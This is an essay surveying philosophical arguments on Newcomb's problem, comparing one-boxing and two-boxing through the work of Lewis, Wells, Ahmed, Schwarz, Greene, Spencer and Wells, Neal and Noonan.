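Bach's case for ONE depends on the premise that better results are a sign of better reasoning, and the usual case for BOTH on the premise that a dominant act is rational. Most philosophers who have tested these premises were not discussing Bach or Sobel. Noonan takes only the sleeper example from Bach, and Spencer and Wells cite Sobel as one of several writers who rely on dominance.

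### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Bach's quip that two-boxers would rather be right than rich restates an older taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replied to it in 1981 that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers had to accept that a good enough Predictor can reward irrational people. It seems that anyone could agree with this, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a Predictor that instead leaves the million only for people it expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory counts as irrational.

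Let x be the probability of the million given ONE, and y its probability given BOTH. By the evidential calculation, ONE is better when x is greater than y + 0.001, since $1,000 is worth as much as a 0.001 chance of a million. If ONE is irrational, the new Predictor leaves the million for people who take one box, so x is close to 1 and y is close to 0, which makes ONE rational. If BOTH is irrational, y is close to 1 and x is close to 0, which makes BOTH rational. If the two choices tie, neither is irrational and the Predictor never leaves a million, so BOTH is $1,000 better and they don't tie. Every case ends in a contradiction, so there could be no such Predictor.

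For an evidential decision theorist, expecting the million to go with a certain choice is a reason to make that choice, so she can't also expect it to go to people who choose irrationally. Lewis's answer is therefore part of the two-boxer's view, and a one-boxer can consistently reject it. Lewis regretted this and called the result a standoff, since he could go on thinking that the winnings proved nothing while one-boxers went on disagreeing.

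### Unequal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports Lewis's answer with a case called Bluecomb. It uses the usual boxes, but the opaque box contains the million only if a reliable observer judged yesterday that the chooser has blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box, and green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue nearly always gets $1,000,000 and Green nearly always gets $1,000, but nobody would conclude that Blue chooses better. Blue leaves $1,000 behind every time and is rich only because the observer favours blue eyes.

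Wells gives the same explanation for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the Predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with some neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. One-boxers are then rich because they have the property. According to this explanation, called the *opportunity defence*, two-boxers end up poorer because they rarely get an opportunity to win the million.

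Blue knows the colour of her eyes, so taking one box gives her no new evidence about the million, and even evidential decision theory recommends taking both. But the chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the scan showed, and her choice is good evidence of it. A one-boxer can therefore accept that Bluecomb shows greater wealth is not always a sign of better choices, and still claim that it is a sign of them in Newcomb's problem.

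Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, suggests that a fair comparison would measure how much wealth people create, given what was in front of them. If the Predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $900,000, but with the same boxes they would have averaged $901,000 by taking both. Two-boxers average $101,000 and would have averaged $100,000 by taking one. On this measure BOTH always comes out $1,000 ahead. The measure is sensible for comparing investors who start with different fortunes, but one-boxers object that, like the causal calculation, it holds the contents of the boxes fixed while the choice varies.

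### A fair game that evidentialists lose

Wells also describes a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities and followers of evidential decision theory still end up poorer. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The chooser can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box and sets a light:

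| | The predictor expects her to take it free | The predictor expects her to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | On or off at random |
| Invoice in the box | On or off at random | Light off |

She may look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

A causal decision theorist never buys the box, because buying it wastes $3,000 whatever it contains. She keeps her $2,000, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

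An evidential decision theorist would also take the box for free if she didn't look at the light. But suppose she sees that it is on and, for simplicity, that the predictor is never wrong. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, so the box must contain the cheque and she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, the chance of the cheque is only two in three, which is worth about $2,667, so she buys it. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while buying it means an average loss of about $3,667, so she buys it again. She can foresee that looking will lead her to buy the box, at an average loss of $2,000, so she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average.

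The evidential decision theorist might object that she loses only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free after looking. Wells answers that the causal decision theorist can't commit in advance either, yet still does better.

Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He distinguishes four decision problems that Wells's example could describe, and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes the reply to be that the two choosers start in different positions because they have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson thinks the same reasoning would apply to Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, the original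 taunt was unfair too. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to count winnings only when they favour ONE.

Weatherson adds a game in which only the chooser sees how a coin lands. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon that has predicted her strategy guesses how the coin fell. Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, evidential decision theory recommends "Down" and Gallow's causal theory recommends "Up". The evidentialist's announcements reveal how the coin fell, and she averages 42 points. Someone who always says "Up" reveals nothing, so the demon has to guess at random, and she averages 127. But most of her advantage comes from a prize of 400 that she can win only after heads, when the evidentialist also says "Up". If that prize were below 60, the evidentialist would do better, even though the decision after tails, where the two theories differ, would be unchanged.

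One-boxers, in turn, can cite cases against causal decision theory. In Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, a causal decision theorist turns down a free $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer, gaining nothing in return.

### Frankfurt cases

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues against the opportunity defence using an example from the debate about free will. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in which Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if necessary. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he could not have done otherwise.

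In later versions, Black watches for an early sign of the choice so that he can step in before Jones makes it. Suppose Black has hidden a chip in Jones's brain. Jones can't decide to vote for McCain unless a certain brain pattern occurs a few seconds earlier, and if the chip detects that pattern, Black will make him vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama as he always intended. On a common reading, Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

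Ahmed turns this into a Newcomb problem by changing what the two voting buttons do. Pressing O now pays Jones $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that must precede a decision to press M, Black arranges for either button to pay an extra $1,000,000. Pressing M is like taking one box and pressing O is like taking both. Jones knows all this and presses O. The pattern has not occurred, so he gets $1,000.

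Black did nothing to stop Jones from pressing M, so Jones had an opportunity to press it. But Black was ready to make sure that nobody pressed M without getting the million, just as he was ready to make sure that Jones didn't vote for McCain. If Black's readiness took away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain, it also took away Jones's opportunity to press M without getting the million. So Jones could have pressed M, but not without getting the million, which means he had an opportunity to get it.

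A two-boxer's best reply is to define opportunities with non-backtracking conditionals. On this definition, Jones had an opportunity to get the million only if some button would have brought it, given that the pattern had not occurred, and neither button would have. Ahmed accepts that Jones then had no opportunity to get the million. But he concludes only that if Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, then he did have an opportunity to get the million. That claim remains true, because on the same definition Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain, since without the pattern Black would not have stepped in. A two-boxer can therefore keep the opportunity defence only by giving up the common reading of these Frankfurt cases. This is a small concession, because two-boxers already rely on non-backtracking conditionals when they choose, and causal decision theory does not commit them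 to Frankfurt's view of responsibility.

Ahmed also doubts that lacking an opportunity in the two-boxer's sense excuses anyone. He borrows an example from the philosopher William MacAskill in which the transparent box contains a stick of gum and, if the Predictor expected ONE, the opaque box contains a wish that would save a million dying children. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both. But if the opaque box is empty, leaving the gum behind saves nobody, so we can dislike the sort of person who would take the gum without thinking that taking it led to any deaths.

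### A Predictor that rewards two-boxers

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but this time a demon has tried to find out what the chooser would do in the original problem. It leaves the opaque box empty for one-boxers and puts a million in it for two-boxers. Everyone, one-boxers included, would now take both boxes. If the forecasts are correct, the results are:

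| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Schwarz's demon involves no contradiction because it rewards a choice in a different problem, whereas the Predictor that Lewis proved impossible rewarded a choice in the same problem it had set.

Bach can keep his payoff condition if he applies it to one problem at a time, since an argument for ONE is still likely to pay in Newcomb's problem. But whether an argument is good then depends heavily on the Predictor's policy. If the dominance argument is bad because the people it convinces get $1,000 from the Predictor, it is odd that people convinced by the same argument would get $1,001,000 with the demon.

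The Revenge is a bigger problem for Gauthier's view that it is rational to act on a profitable disposition, because a disposition lasts from one problem to the next. Whether being a one-boxer is profitable depends on how often one meets each kind of predictor. A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that people constantly reward those they expect to be trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz agreed that Newcomb-like situations might be common if people cared only about things like money. But people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, which changes the payoffs.

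Greene (2018) gives the most careful defence of judging by success in *Success-First Decision Theories*. Greene compares decision theory to drug testing and asks what the experiment varies. If it varies the act and holds fixed everything the act can't affect, BOTH does better by $1,000. If it varies the theory people follow, and the Predictor responds to that, people whose theory recommends ONE do better. Bach's test of arguments resembles the second experiment, but a chooser already facing the boxes can't change which theory the Predictor found her following.

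Greene also requires that success carry over to other cases, and evidential decision theory fails this requirement. If both boxes are transparent, evidential and causal decision theorists alike take both and tend to end up poor. The million goes to people who would leave the visible $1,000, so anyone who judges reasoning by winnings alone seems committed to leaving it too.

### When a dominated act is rational

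According to the causal dominance principle, it is irrational to choose an act if some other act would be better in every state that the chooser knows she can't influence. In one of Spencer and Wells's counterexamples, a firefighter has calculated how good it would be to enter a building by each of three doors, but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the others scored 10 and 0, but not which of them scored 10, and she has no time to recalculate. She should take the middle door, even if the right-hand door is in fact better in every state.

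A defender of dominance could limit the principle to people who know which acts dominate. That would not help with the second counterexample. A white button is connected to a white box and a black button to a black box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected the chooser not to pick, and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 if she presses with her right hand, but the predictor is 90 per cent reliable about right-handed presses and only 50 per cent reliable about left-handed ones. On average she can expect

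Right hand: 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15

Left hand: 0.5 × $100 = $50

Whichever button she presses, she would get $5 more by using her right hand, because the money is already in place. But Spencer and Wells think she should use her left hand.

This sounds a lot like a one-boxer's reasoning. They answer that everyone in the button case chooses in a room with the same $105, whereas one-boxers usually choose in rooms with more than a million dollars and two-boxers in rooms with $1,000. The cases also differ in what the chooser can know. If she expects to press the white button with her right hand, she will think that the $100 is in the black box and that she is making a mistake, but someone who expects to take both boxes will not think she is making one.

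Spencer and Wells's own argument for BOTH builds on this difference. They hold that a chooser is rationally required to choose an act if she can know that it would in fact bring her the most, and would still know this after learning that she will choose it. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't know how much BOTH would bring, but she knows that it would bring $1,000 more than ONE, and she still knows this after deciding on BOTH.

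The best reply is that what an act "would in fact bring" is the wrong measure of how good it is. Ahmed suggested another measure to Spencer and Wells: an act is as good as one would expect it to be given all the facts about which the choice provides no evidence. The contents of the opaque box are not among those facts, so ONE comes out ahead. Spencer and Wells object that this measure gives strange results elsewhere. Suppose a chooser can take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expected her not to take, or $50 in each if it expected her to take the envelope. If box A contains the $100, it seems obvious that taking A would be best, but on Ahmed's measure it would be best to take the envelope. This counts against the measure, although Spencer and Wells admit that the view is coherent.

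They face their own difficulty because they think a chooser who doesn't know where the money is should take the envelope here and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated*, the boxes hold $200 in total, and the chooser can take the envelope free or pay $20 for it. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expects her to pay. Someone who shares both judgements should presumably take the envelope without paying. But the evidential calculation favours paying, the causal one favours a box, and no weighted average of the two favours the free envelope. Neither do theories that Gallow and Spencer had designed partly to fit both judgements. This doesn't refute the argument for BOTH, but it makes the argument harder to fit into a general theory.

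### Prediction by simulation

All these arguments for BOTH assume that the choice can't affect what is in the box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, agrees that it can't if the Predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. Such a Predictor could exist today and wouldn't have to be very accurate for the two decision theories to give different answers. Neal thinks that when people consider realistic cases like this, common sense supports BOTH.

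But Neal argues that a nearly perfect Predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a person deliberating can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is simulated, her decision causes the Predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Even a 1 per cent chance of this would be worth $10,000 to a chooser who wants the real person to get the money, far more than the $1,000 she might give up. Causal decision theory then recommends ONE as well.

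This could give Bach an argument for ONE that many two-boxers would accept and that would not depend on his payoff condition. But his Predictor feeds a psychological profile into a theory, which may not amount to a simulation. A teacher can often tell which mistake a pupil will make without reproducing the pupil's thoughts, and a good enough psychological theory might predict choices the same way. If so, the choice still has no effect on what is in the box.

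### What a two-boxer is aiming at

Noonan argues that a two-boxer can't give a satisfactory account of what she is trying to achieve. A one-boxer wants a million dollars and expects to get it by taking one box. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects to get $1,000 and has to admit that if she takes one box, she will probably get a million. So her aim can't be to do what will get her the most money. It can only be to get more than she *would* if she took one box.

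Noonan thinks an aim of this kind can justify an act only if, together with the person's beliefs, it leads to an aim that she can state without a "would". He imagines a businessman obsessed with making more than his rival would in his place. The businessman believes the rival would make $1,000,000, so he aims to make more than $1,000,000. This second aim gives him a reason to reject an easy deal worth $900,000, but no reason to prefer a deal worth $3,000,000 to one worth $2,000,000.

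The committed two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty, so her aim of getting more than she would by taking it alone amounts to getting more than nothing. But she can't deny that she will also get more than nothing if she takes one box, since all the evidence is that she will get a million. So this aim gives her no reason to prefer BOTH.

She could instead give a reason that doesn't use the word "would": she wants to go home with everything in the two boxes. But if she cares only about money, she has no reason to want this for its own sake. Someone who left $1,000 behind and has $1,000,000 is better off than someone who took everything and has $1,000. To explain why she should take everything, she has to add that she would be poorer if she didn't.

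A better reply is to reject Noonan's principle. Suppose a pill makes headaches milder, and a man tends to take it when a migraine is coming because of an early symptom too faint for him to notice. He nearly always has some pain on days when he takes the pill, and nearly always has none on other days. He takes it to have less pain than he would without it. That seems a good reason, but Noonan's principle rules it out, because the man has to admit that he will probably have no pain if he doesn't take the pill.

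A one-boxer might answer that the man can already infer from his urge to take the pill that a migraine is coming, so not taking it would no longer be a good sign. But a chooser who leans toward BOTH has a similar clue about what Bach's Predictor foresaw.
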